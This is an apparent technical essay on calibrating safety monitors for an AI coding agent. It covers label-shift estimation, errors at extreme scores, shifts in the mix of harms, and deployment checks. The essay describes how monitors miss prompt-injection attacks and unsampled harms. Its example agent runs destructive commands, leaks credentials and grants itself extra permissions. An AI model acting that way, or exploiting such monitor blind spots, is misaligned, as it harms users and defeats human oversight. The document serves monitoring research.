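Black-box shift estimation extends the Rogan–Gladen idea to several classes and doesn't need calibrated scores. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class when the truth is each class. For every predicted class i,

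share of deployment predicted as i = Σ over true classes j of C(i, j) × w(j)

Here C(i, j) is the share of the labelled set that belongs to class j and that the classifier predicts as i, and w(j) is class j's share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the labelled set. Evaluators measure C on the enriched set and the left-hand side on unlabelled traffic, then solve for w. In the example, w is 0.0002 for harmful actions and 1.9998 for benign ones. Multiplying the harmful-action weight by one half, the harmful share of the labelled set, gives π = 0.01%.

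The method requires label shift, at least one labelled example of every class that occurs in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. The last condition fails if the classifier can't tell two classes apart. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a "soft" version, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted classes. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error. The bound is looser when the classifier is poor or some class is rare in the labelled set, so enriching the labelled set helps. But the bound applies to the absolute error in w. An error of 0.01 would be trivial for benign actions and 50 times the true value for harmful ones.

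These estimates also depend heavily on the assumption of label shift. Suppose the agent's alarm rate rises from 1.008% to 1.1%. If the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged, π must have risen almost thirteenfold, to 0.127%. If instead each alarm is as likely as before to be a real harm, π has risen by 7%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains that assuming stable error rates amplifies an observed change and can push an estimate to 0 or 100%, while assuming that each score keeps the same meaning dampens the change. It also finds that the choice of assumption matters less with a stronger classifier. Unlabelled traffic alone usually isn't enough to tell which assumption is right.

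### Have these methods worked at low rates?

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data split evenly between classes, then tested it on sets where the true share of one class was as low as 10%. When the true share was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) found that whether EM or the newer confusion-matrix methods worked better for modern neural networks depended on calibration. Alexandari and colleagues measured the average squared error in the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the most extreme shifts and 8,000 cases, uncalibrated EM had an error of 0.0080, compared with 0.0009 for the soft confusion-matrix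 method. After a calibration that included a constant for each class, EM's error was 0.0002 and the other method's was 0.0010. For two classes, this calibration is the small logistic regression on log-odds that developers should run before the prior correction. Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the likelihood does not have the misleading local peaks that Saerens and colleagues had worried about.

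In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani similarly found that EM helped only when the classifier was calibrated and there were very few classes. Otherwise, it often failed to converge and made the estimates worse.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a method that updates its estimate of the class shares one case at a time. It first counts the predicted classes of the cases where the classifier is most confident to get an initial estimate. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the current shares, and adds the most likely class to the count. On CIFAR-10 with extreme shifts and 2,500 calibration cases, its error was 0.0021, versus 0.0032 for EM with the same calibration.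 Without calibration, a confusion-matrix method beat both.

The incremental method looks unsuitable for the agent because it counts every case as its most likely class. Once the estimated rate is near 0.01%, it counts harmful actions as benign unless they score above 0.9999. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when they corrected their classifier with the estimated shares. Under extreme shifts, its accuracy rose slightly, but its average recall across classes fell significantly.

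None of these experiments shows that a method can recover a rate near 0.01%. The lowest share that Alexandari and colleagues set directly was 1%. In that test, which used 8,000 handwritten digits, EM's typical error across the ten classes was about 0.2 percentage points, 20 times the agent's harm rate. They also drew class shares at random, as did Zhang and colleagues, and some of those shares were close to zero. But both groups averaged the errors over all classes, so a tenfold error in a tiny share would hardly have affected the results.

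### The right average with the wrong probabilities

Even a perfect estimate of π doesn't determine the probability that each action is harmful. In the example, the prior correction gives an action with an alarm a 0.79% probability of harm and one without an alarm 0.002%. An engineer could instead multiply all the balanced-set probabilities by the same constant, chosen so that they average 0.01% in deployment. The probability of harm would then be 0.056% with an alarm and 0.0095% without one. Both methods match the base rate, but their probabilities of harm after an alarm differ by a factor of 14.

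*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies this problem for credit risk, where banks often know the overall default rate but not yet which borrowers will default. In an invented example, a model built where 1% of borrowers default must be adjusted for a population where 5% do. Tasche compared eight methods. Seven produced an average of 4.9% or 5.0%, and the prior correction produced 6.0%. The individual probabilities differed widely. Five methods kept the implied AUROC close to its original value of 0.80. The other three, including the prior correction, implied values between 0.93 and 0.95, as if the model had become much better at ranking borrowers just because the default rate had changed.

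The prior correction missed the target because Tasche had deliberately chosen a population that label shift could not have produced. This suggests two checks on a prior correction. The corrected probabilities should average to π over deployment traffic, and the AUROC they imply should match the one measured on the enriched set. If either check fails, then π, the calibration or the assumption of label shift is wrong. But passing the first check means little when harm is very rare. Averaging the corrected probabilities is the same as one round of EM, so in the example a π of 0.1% would give an average of 0.095% and appear almost correct.

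Tasche recommends methods that match both the base rate and the AUROC. This is sensible when label shift is doubtful, but the evaluators then have to assume that the monitor ranks real actions as well as it ranked the enriched ones. Tasche's example also doesn't include base rates below 1%, so it gives little evidence of how the methods would compare at the agent's rate.

### Reporting a probability when the base rate is uncertain

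Evaluators can repeat the prior correction with the lower and upper limits of π to get a range for the corrected probability. If an audit finds three harmful actions in 30,000, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a 9% probability of harm, with a range of 2% to 23%. This range covers only the uncertainty in π, not errors in the monitor's calibration.

For a decision about a single action, one number is more useful than a range. The evaluators can correct the score for each plausible value of π and average the results, weighting each value by its probability given the audit. If they considered all values of π equally likely before the audit, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of about 11%. This is higher than 9% because the uncertainty about π extends further upwards than downwards. For low scores, the corrected probability is nearly proportional to π, so they can correct the score once,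 using the average π.

This approach is particularly helpful after an audit that finds no harmful actions. Setting π to zero would make every corrected probability zero, and using the upper limit of 3/n would make them all too high. But after such an audit, the estimate depends on the evaluators' prior. With 30,000 clean labels, two standard uninformative priors give an average π of 0.0033% and 0.0017%, so evaluators should report which one they used.

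If π comes from a corrected flag rate, its uncertainty has to include the uncertainty in the error rates too. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling both the main and validation data and recalculating the estimate each time. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* instead assigns probability distributions to the prevalence and the test's error rates together, which also rules out negative estimates.

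An error in π shifts every probability in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over many actions. Using the estimate of π from the audit that found three harmful actions, 1,000 actions that score 0.9 should include 0.9 harmful ones, with a range of 0.2 to 2.6. For a million such actions, the range still spans a factor of 14, from about 190 to 2,600. If evaluators also publish the likelihood ratio for each score, s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ, anyone with a better estimate of π, or a different deployment to which label shift also applies, can multiply that ratio by their own prior odds of harm, π/(1 − π), to get the corrected odds.

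## Small errors in extreme scores

Even with an exact base rate, a prior correction gives useful probabilities only if the monitor's highest scores are accurate. At the agent's base rate of 0.01%, every enriched-set score from 0 to 0.99 corresponds to a deployment probability below 1%. All the probabilities between 1% and 100% come from scores above 0.99, where the test set has very few benign actions.

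If the monitor is calibrated on the set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign actions, at least 99% of the actions that score above 0.99 are harmful. Since the set has only 1,000 harmful actions, at most about ten benign actions can score above 0.99, and at most one above 0.999. The expected number above 0.9999 is at most 0.1. Yet these few benign actions are the only evidence of whether a score of 0.999 should have been 0.996.

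### How the correction magnifies errors

Suppose the base rate is correct but the monitor is overconfident, so its log-odds should be multiplied by 0.8 (the slope c in the recalibration formula).

| Score | True harmful share in the enriched set | Gap | Deployment probability from the score | True deployment probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.853 | 0.047 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
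| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.015 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.0005 | 50% | 14% |

The gap of 0.003 between 0.999 and 0.996 is too small to notice on an ordinary calibration plot, which shows the harmful share at each score. After the correction, however, this gap makes the estimated probability of harm nearly four times too high. The monitor would also block too much, because the true probability of harm at the earlier threshold of 0.9902 is about 0.4% instead of the intended 1%.

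The corrected odds are proportional to s/(1 − s), which near the top of the scale depends almost entirely on 1 − s. Moving from 0.996 to 0.999 changes s by 0.3% but divides 1 − s by four. For a small error in s, the magnification is the derivative of the corrected probability p:

dp/ds = p(1 − p) / [s(1 − s)]

At a score of 0.5, the correction shrinks an error 2,500-fold. At 0.9999, it magnifies an error 2,500-fold.

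Rounding can do similar damage. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, which is common in AI, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so 0.999 rounds to 1. Developers should therefore calculate and save log-odds at higher precision.

### How many benign cases a high probability requires

As noted earlier, at 80% recall, half of the agent's alarms are real only if the false-positive rate is about 0.008%, or 8×10⁻⁵. An alarm is then about 10,000 times as likely on a harmful action as on a benign one. By the rule of three, we would need 37,500 benign cases without a false alarm to support a rate that low (3/(8×10⁻⁵)).

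| Share of alarms that are real | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-positive rate at 80% recall | Benign cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 0.8% | 380 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 0.07% | 4,200 |
| 50% | 9,999 | 0.008% | 37,500 |
| 90% | 89,991 | 0.0009% | 337,000 |

The example's test set has 1,000 benign actions. Even if none of them triggered an alarm, we could only conclude that at least 2.6% of alarms in deployment are real. A corrected probability of 50% would depend on assuming that the pattern at lower scores continues into a range with no benign cases.

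These numbers are minimums. A monitor with half the permitted false-positive rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 37,500 cases. After one false alarm, the developers would need about 59,000 cases to support the same claim. A stricter threshold that caught only 20% of harmful actions would need 150,000 clean cases. The result is also an average over all actions above the threshold, and those just above it are less likely to be harmful than that average.

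Benign actions are plentiful in deployment. The developers can run the monitor on 37,500 random actions and review only those that trigger an alarm, about three of which should be harmful. They can still estimate recall from the enriched set if label shift holds.

The benign cases have to come from the traffic the monitor will see. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. For one detector, ProtectAI-v2, a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts also flagged 40% of benign documents and 46% of benign prompts containing words typical of attacks.

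### Why expected calibration error misses the problem

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual share of positives:

ECE = Σ over bins (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of positives − mean score|

The top bin covers scores from 0.9 to 1, which for the agent correspond to deployment probabilities from 0.09% to 100%. If 40% of the test set scored 0.999 when the true probability was 0.996, the error would add only 0.0012 to ECE. Scores that are too high can also cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin.

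ECE is no better on deployment data. In the example, a monitor that gave every action a probability of zero would have an ECE of 0.0001. Biswas proves that m attacks with scores near zero can add at most m/N to the ECE over N cases, so 20 missed harmful actions in a million would add at most 0.00002.

In one of Biswas's tests, Meta's detector Prompt-Guard-2 scored 60 documents with injected scams or misinformation and 778 benign ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was low, at 0.062, but a detector that gave every document a zero would have had an ECE of 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt-Guard-2's error was 0.907.

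The larger figure isn't a pure measure of calibration either. A detector that gave every document a probability of 7.2%, the share of attacks in the set, would be calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The same caution applies to *EVEREST* (2026), a model that forecasts rare events such as solar flares. Its calibration error was 0.0097 on 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 on 104 periods with one. When events are rare and hard to predict, a calibrated model gives most of them low probabilities, so its error on those events alone is high.

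Other measures respond more strongly to errors near 1. Consider 1,000 enriched actions with the same score, 996 of them harmful and four benign:

| Measure | Monitor reports 0.996 | Monitor reports 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0.003 |
| Brier score | 0.00398 | 0.00399 |
| Log loss | 0.0261 | 0.0286 |
| Expected number of benign actions | 4 | 1 |
| Observed number of benign actions | 4 | 4 |

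The error raises the Brier score by 0.2% and log loss by 10%. Log loss is better for extreme scores, but it also depends on how well the monitor ranks actions, so it is most useful for comparing the same monitor before and after recalibration.

Comparing observed and expected counts shows the fourfold error directly. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) turn this comparison into a single number, the Calibrated Size Ratio. Each wrong prediction scores 1/(1 − confidence), each correct one scores zero, and the ratio is the average score. It should be close to 1 for a calibrated model and is 4 for the overconfident monitor in the table. They prove that a model with at least one wrong prediction can have an ECE below 1/N and still have an arbitrarily large ratio. They also argue that a gap at confidence c should be judged relative to 1 − c, the quantity that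 matters most in the prior correction.

No measure can make up for a lack of data. If a calibrated monitor scored 1,000 actions at 0.999, four or more would still turn out to be benign about 2% of the time. Because the counts are small, exact binomial or Poisson limits are safer than a normal approximation. In simulations by Martin-Maroto and colleagues with 100 cases, calibrated models exceeded a three-standard-deviation limit in 0.7% of runs, compared with the 0.13% that a normal distribution predicts.

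### Recalibrating when the top of the scale is sparse

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one number, the temperature. *UniGuard* (2026) uses it as a baseline for calibrating safety classifiers and notes that it never changes which class the model predicts. A temperature of 1.25 would correct the overconfident monitor, since dividing by 1.25 equals multiplying by 0.8. It can't correct a monitor whose scores are all too high, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Logistic recalibration also fits a constant, so it can correct both errors.

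With either method, the many cases in the middle of the scale help determine the scores at the top. This uses a small test set efficiently, but it assumes that the same straight line holds all the way up. Even if it does, a small error in the slope, c, can cause a large error in an extreme score. If c has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for a score that should correct to 50% runs from about 29% to 71%, before counting uncertainty in the constant.

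Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, without assuming a linear relationship. Each step equals the harmful share of the cases on it. If the 400 highest-scoring cases in the test set are all harmful, the top step is exactly 1. The prior correction leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so the monitor would report that actions with these scores are certain to be harmful in deployment. But zero false alarms among 1,000 benign actions, with 40% of harmful actions above the threshold, only supports a probability of at least 1.3%.

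*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that a finite number of bins can't measure the true calibration error of methods that output a continuous range of probabilities. It proposes fitting a smooth function first, dividing the cases into bins with equal numbers of cases, and replacing each output with the function's average in its bin. The error is then measurable, and the method needs less data than estimating every bin separately. For the agent, though, a top bin containing a tenth of the test cases would lump together actions with very different deployment probabilities.

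Logistic recalibration is the best default for a set as small as the one in the example. Developers should again fit it on held-out cases, as in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026). They should label as an extrapolation any probability higher than the benign cases can support. Isotonic regression becomes reasonable once each of its top steps contains at least a few dozen benign cases.

### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

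*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) measured the calibration of 13 guard models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Averaged over seven test sets, ECE ranged from 8.75 percentage points for the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8 for the 2B version of Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7 and 12.6 points, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. A model that gave every case 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's higher loss suggests that it made some errors with extreme confidence, which a prior correction would magnify.

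Calibration also varied greatly between test sets. Granite Guardian's ECE was 3.3 points on one set of model responses and 65 points on harmless prompts that look dangerous. *CorrectGuard* (2026) added another model to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, but its best combination still had an ECE of 20.6 points on 13 held-out data sets. None of these averages shows how accurate the scores above 0.99 are.

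Reasoning before a verdict can make extreme scores less informative. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning generally improved accuracy but pushed scores towards 0 and 1, even when the verdict was wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe cases with reasoning and 40.0% without it. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that a reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. A monitor like this gives little more than a yes-or-no alarm, so developers should measure its recall and false-positive rate and calculate the probability of harm from those. For half of the agent's alarms to be real at 80% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.008%,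 which is 125 times lower than the 1% in *Reasoning's Razor*.

By contrast, Na's guard without reasoning had an ECE of 4.3 points, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5. But successful recalibration depends on the cases used to fit it. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) recalibrated a Polish safety classifier on part of a benchmark in which 505 of 520 prompts involved crime and almost none were safe. The fitted temperature for crime, 4.3, raised the score of a typical safe text to about 0.3, above the fitted threshold of 0.025. The classifier then flagged every safe text as crime, although its F1 score on the benchmark, pooled over all categories, was 0.93.

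Górski and colleagues refitted the temperatures and thresholds on data that included many safe texts, and the share of safe texts flagged fell to 5.5%. But the refit also lowered the average F1 score across categories on the original benchmark from 0.70 to 0.50. A false-positive rate of 5.5% would still mean about 55,000 false alarms a week for the coding agent.

Górski and colleagues' results also show that whether recalibration appears to help can depend on the metric. On the crime-heavy benchmark, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but raised ECE from 0.092 to 0.107. They conclude that temperature scaling worked where Platt scaling and isotonic regression failed. However, they fitted those two methods to different data and tested them on an earlier version of the classifier, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

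Good results on an enriched set may not predict precision in real use. On a Polish benchmark where 43.7% of prompts were harmful, Bielik Guard had a lower F1 score (0.475) than HerBERT-PL-Guard (0.816) and Qwen3Guard (0.766). On real traffic, Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of prompts. Its developers reported a precision of 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard on that traffic. They did not report recall, so these figures don't show which guard is better overall.

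New attacks can make a detector's scores misleading without harming its ranking. Biswas set each detector's threshold on ordinary prompts, then tested it on documents with hidden instructions to change the model's task. A general language model used as a judge had an AUROC of 0.91 but missed 80.5% of these attacks. Recalibrating the judge or moving its threshold could catch some of the attacks it missed. Three specialised detectors had AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.63, and they missed at least 96% of the attacks even with thresholds reset to flag 1% of the benign documents. Neither recalibration nor a prior correction can fix such poor ranking. Across the tests, the attacks these detectors missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. The agent's prior correction would turn a score of 0.001 into a probability of one in ten million.

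### Checking corrected scores in deployment

Errors near the top of the scale are much easier to find in deployment traffic than in the enriched set, because deployment includes many high-scoring benign actions that the enriched set lacks. Suppose reviewers label 100 deployment actions that scored 0.999. If the score is right, about nine should be harmful, and they have less than a 2% chance of finding three or fewer. If the true enriched score is 0.996, they will find three or fewer about three-quarters of the time. Detecting the same error in the enriched set would take over 1,000 actions with that score.

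A check could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the monitor, the recalibration and π before anyone labels the new cases. Count missing scores separately. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that three reasoning models returned no valid scores under a 16-token limit, and software can mistake an empty answer for a default score.
2. Group a week of actions by corrected probability, with narrow groups at the top, such as 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50% and above 50%.
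3. Draw a random sample from each group, including a few hundred actions from each of the top groups if there are enough. Reviewers should label them without seeing the scores.
4. Add up the corrected probabilities in each sample and compare the total with the number of harmful actions found, using an exact interval. If the chance of selection varied within a group, weight both totals by one divided by that chance.
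5. Use the pattern across groups to decide what to repair, then test the repair on a different week.

The check needs several groups because different errors can look the same at one score. The table shows the expected results for two errors if reviewers label 200 actions at each of three scores. In the first, the monitor is overconfident, with a slope of 0.8. In the second, the monitor's scores are right but π is four times too high.

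| Corrected probability | Harmful actions predicted | Found if the monitor is overconfident | Found if π is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 27 | 40 |
| 9.1% | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.0% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At 9.1%, overconfidence and a wrong base rate give the same result, so the reviewers need the group at 50% to tell them apart. Correcting overconfidence requires a new slope, while correcting a wrong base rate requires only a new offset. If neither pattern fits, the kinds of action being monitored may have changed. Reviewers also learn little from this check about the lowest scores, because they will usually find no harm there and can only report an upper limit on its rate.

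Between reviews, developers can watch for changes in unlabelled scores. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method correctly detected 86.8% of the changes tested, but most of those changes replaced benign prompts with mostly harmful ones. If the agent's harm rate rose tenfold, to 0.1%, a window of 200 actions would still contain only 0.2 harmful ones on average. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on mixed production traffic until Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic. When harm is as rare as the agent's, the weekly count of actions scoring above 0.999 is a more sensitive signal, and a sharp change in it is a good reason to repeat the review.

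## When enrichment changes which kinds of harm are sampled

A prior correction assumes that red-team harm and real harm differ only in how common they are. If most of the red team's examples are leaked passwords while most of the agent's real failures are destructive commands, no single multiplier can correct the probabilities for both.

Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, distinguishes prior probability shift from source component shift. In prior probability shift, also called label shift, only the class proportions change. In source component shift, the data come from several sources, and the amount each source contributes changes. Red-teaming usually causes both, because it makes harm more common and changes the mix of harms.

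### A multiplier for each kind

Number the kinds of harm k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let k = 0 stand for benign actions. Let π_k be the share of deployment actions that are of kind k, ρ_k the share in the enriched set, and f_k(x) the probability that an action of kind k looks like x. Assume that actions of any one kind look the same in both places, so f_k doesn't change. With s for the probability of harm in the enriched set and p for the probability in deployment,

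s/(1 − s) = Σ ρ_k·f_k(x) / [ρ_0·f_0(x)]

p/(1 − p) = Σ π_k·f_k(x) / [π_0·f_0(x)]

where the sums run over the harmful kinds. Dividing the second line by the first removes f_0 and gives the multiplier for the odds:

multiplier = (ρ_0/π_0) × Σ π_k·f_k(x) / Σ ρ_k·f_k(x)

Now let r_k(x) be the probability, in the enriched set, that the action is of kind k if it is harmful. By Bayes' rule this is ρ_k·f_k(x) divided by the sum of the same product over all harmful kinds, so

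multiplier = (ρ_0/π_0) × Σ r_k(x) × π_k/ρ_k

The right multiplier is therefore the average of π_k/ρ_k over the kinds of harm the action might involve, multiplied by ρ_0/π_0 to correct for the benign cases. If the red team kept the harm mix unchanged, every π_k/ρ_k equals π/ρ and the formula reduces to the ordinary prior correction. Otherwise the multiplier depends on x, and using a single multiplier for all actions produces an error that varies between them.

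### Destructive commands and credential leaks

Suppose the coding agent's 100 harmful actions per million consist of 90 destructive commands and 10 leaks of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The red team found leaks easier to produce, so its 1,000 harmful actions consist of 100 destructive commands and 900 leaks. The enriched set still has 1,000 benign actions.

| | Destructive commands | Credential leaks | Single prior correction |
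|---|---|---|---|
| Per million deployment actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| In the enriched set of 2,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| π_k/ρ_k | 0.0018 | 0.000022 | 0.0002 |
| Multiplier for the odds | 1/1,111 | 1/89,991 | 1/9,999 |
| Probability for a score of 0.999 | 47% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Score that corresponds to 1% | 0.918 | 0.9989 | 0.9902 |

The single correction makes the odds nine times too low for a destructive command and nine times too high for a leak. With the earlier blocking threshold of 0.9902, the monitor would let through destructive commands that score between 0.918 and 0.990, although each is more than 1% likely to be harmful. It would also block apparent leaks that score between 0.990 and 0.9989, which are less than 1% likely to be harmful.

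Some actions could be either kind of harm, such as a command that copies a database to an outside server and then deletes the original. If the two kinds are equally likely for a harmful command like this in the enriched set, the average of 0.0018 and 0.000022 is 0.0009, and a score of 0.999 corresponds to 31%. The single correction is right only for actions that, if harmful, have a 10% chance of being destructive, which is the red team's mix.

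The ranking of actions changes too. An apparent leak that scores about 0.99999 is only as likely to be harmful as a destructive command that scores 0.999. A good AUROC on the enriched set therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking in deployment.

The same is true of recall. Suppose the monitor catches 85% of leaks and 35% of destructive commands. Its recall is 80% on the enriched set, as in the running example, but 40% in deployment. A base rate calculated from confirmed flags and the enriched-set recall would therefore be half the true rate.

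### Checks that pass anyway

Comparing the average corrected probability with the base rate doesn't reveal the problem when probabilities are low. Suppose, for simplicity, that every harmful action of either kind scores 0.9, that the monitor is calibrated on the enriched set for each kind, and that nobody would confuse the two kinds.

| Actions that score 0.9 in a week | Look destructive | Look like leaks | Total |
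|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 11,200 | 100,000 | 111,200 |
| Corrected probability | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Harmful actions predicted | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Harmful actions in fact | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The corrected probabilities add up to the right total, even though they rank the kinds of harm in the wrong order. The total is right for any mix of kinds. At low probabilities p is nearly equal to its odds, and almost all deployment actions are benign, so averaging the corrected odds over deployment cancels f_0. This leaves (π/ρ) × Σ ρ_k, which equals π because the ρ_k add up to ρ.

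A check within narrow groups of scores also passes in this example, because both kinds have the same score. For actions that score 0.9, the corrected probability is right on average even though it is wrong for each action. The other check Tasche's work suggests is to compare the AUROC implied by the corrected probabilities with the AUROC measured on the enriched set. This also passes at low probabilities, because the corrected probabilities imply the red team's harm mix and therefore its AUROC.

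If the two kinds score differently, a check by score group finds an error, but reviewers may misread it. Suppose destructive commands score 0.9 and leaks 0.999. Reviewers would find about nine times as many harmful actions as predicted at 0.9, and about an eighth as many at 0.999. An overconfident monitor also gives probabilities that are too spread out, so reviewers might fit a new slope when the real cause is the harm mix. The totals would still be close, with 93 harmful actions predicted and 100 found. Reviewers could identify the cause only by counting harmful actions by kind.

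### Kinds that the set leaves out

As ρ_k shrinks towards zero, π_k/ρ_k grows without limit. At zero, the enriched set contains no information about kind k, and rescaling the monitor's score can't supply it. The correct deployment odds include an extra term, π_k·f_k(x) / [π_0·f_0(x)], that doesn't depend on the score.

Suppose that in 20 of every million actions the agent also gives itself wider permissions than it should, and the red team never thought of this. The monitor might score such a command at 0.01, which the prior correction turns into one in a million. The true probability that the command is harmful is 50% if harmless uses of it are equally common in deployment, and 100% if there are none. The corrected probability could be too low by any factor, because the monitor could have given the command an even lower score.

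A more accurate base rate would not help. If an audit found all 120 harmful actions per million and the developers raised π accordingly, the corrected odds of every action would rise by about 20%. The permission changes would still have probabilities near one in a million, and the probabilities for the known kinds would now be too high on average.

Research on changing mixtures usually excludes this case by assumption. *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) proposes a way to track the changing weights of several sources, but it requires each source to have had some weight in the training data. It notes that without this condition, the change may not count as source component shift.

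Developers also cannot rely on unlabelled data to reveal that a category is missing. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studies a related problem, in which one group of patients was labelled under a standard that lacked one of the classes. The methods it tested for estimating class shares and detecting mismatches did not reveal the gap, and the researchers had to learn of it from the documentation. The equivalent document for a red team is a list of the kinds of harm it attempted.

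Correcting for the true class shares doesn't help when a monitor can't detect a class. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, includes one data source on which the classifiers' precision and recall for the highest risk level were both zero, and remained zero after a prior correction with the true shares. On another source, where the inputs carried some signal, the same correction raised precision from 0.25 to 0.37 and lowered recall from 0.34 to 0.25, as usually happens when a correction lowers a class's assumed share.

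### The benign cases have a mix too

Benign actions also come in different kinds, and evaluators rarely sample them in their natural proportions. The multiplier is then the average of π/ρ over the harmful kinds the action might be, divided by the same average over the benign kinds it might be.

Evaluators often add hard negatives, which are benign cases that closely resemble harm. Suppose hard negatives, such as deletions that the user had asked for, make up half of the 1,000 benign actions in the enriched set but 1% of benign actions in deployment. Suppose also that the harm mix is unchanged and that the monitor can't distinguish any of the harmful actions from the hard negatives. The enriched set has 1,000 harmful actions and 500 hard negatives, so the monitor correctly gives all of them a score of 0.67. A week of deployment has 100 harmful actions and 9,999 hard negatives, so the true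 probability that one of these actions is harmful is 1%. The prior correction gives 0.02%, which is 50 times too low, because it assumes that hard negatives are as common among benign actions in deployment as in the enriched set.

Checking the average does catch this error. The corrected probabilities of these 10,099 actions sum to two, but reviewers would find 100 harmful actions. Developers might still respond by raising π fiftyfold, which would correct the probabilities for the suspicious actions but make those for the rest wrong.

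Hard negatives can also be too rare in a test set. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 random tweets from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Offensive tweets that were not hate speech outnumbered hate speech in all 12 samples, by a factor of 2.5 in French and 19 in Portuguese. Even with the best detector for each language or country, these offensive tweets made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. A test set with equal numbers of hateful and offensive tweets would therefore overstate a detector's precision for every language and country sampled.

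The opposite error arises when a common kind of benign case is missing. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used collection of tweets that contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators and few harmless tweets about football. They found that a classifier trained on this collection labelled 70% of 500 random tweets mentioning football or sport as abusive, when at most 5% were. A prior correction would have lowered all the scores without removing the association between football and abuse.

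A coding monitor could go wrong in the same way if its destructive examples mostly involve databases and its benign examples never do. It would then give high scores to routine database maintenance. If such maintenance made up 1% of the agent's traffic and the monitor flagged 70% of it, the monitor would raise 7,000 false alarms a week.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have known since 1978 that a test's accuracy depends on which patients they try it on. They call this the spectrum effect. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, which is called recall when evaluating monitors, and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

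Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how a test's measured accuracy depends on which people are studied. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the dividing line. A study that compares obviously ill hospital patients with healthy volunteers includes few such people, so the test looks more accurate than it is. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in such a study, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If a doctor correctly assumes that 10% of their patients have an infection, the first pair of figures implies that a positive result is right 78% of the time, while the second implies 50%.

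Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, found a large difference in real data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. All the women also had a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix), and a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal.

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with disease | 5% | 62% |
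| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive smear | 12.3 | 2.3 |

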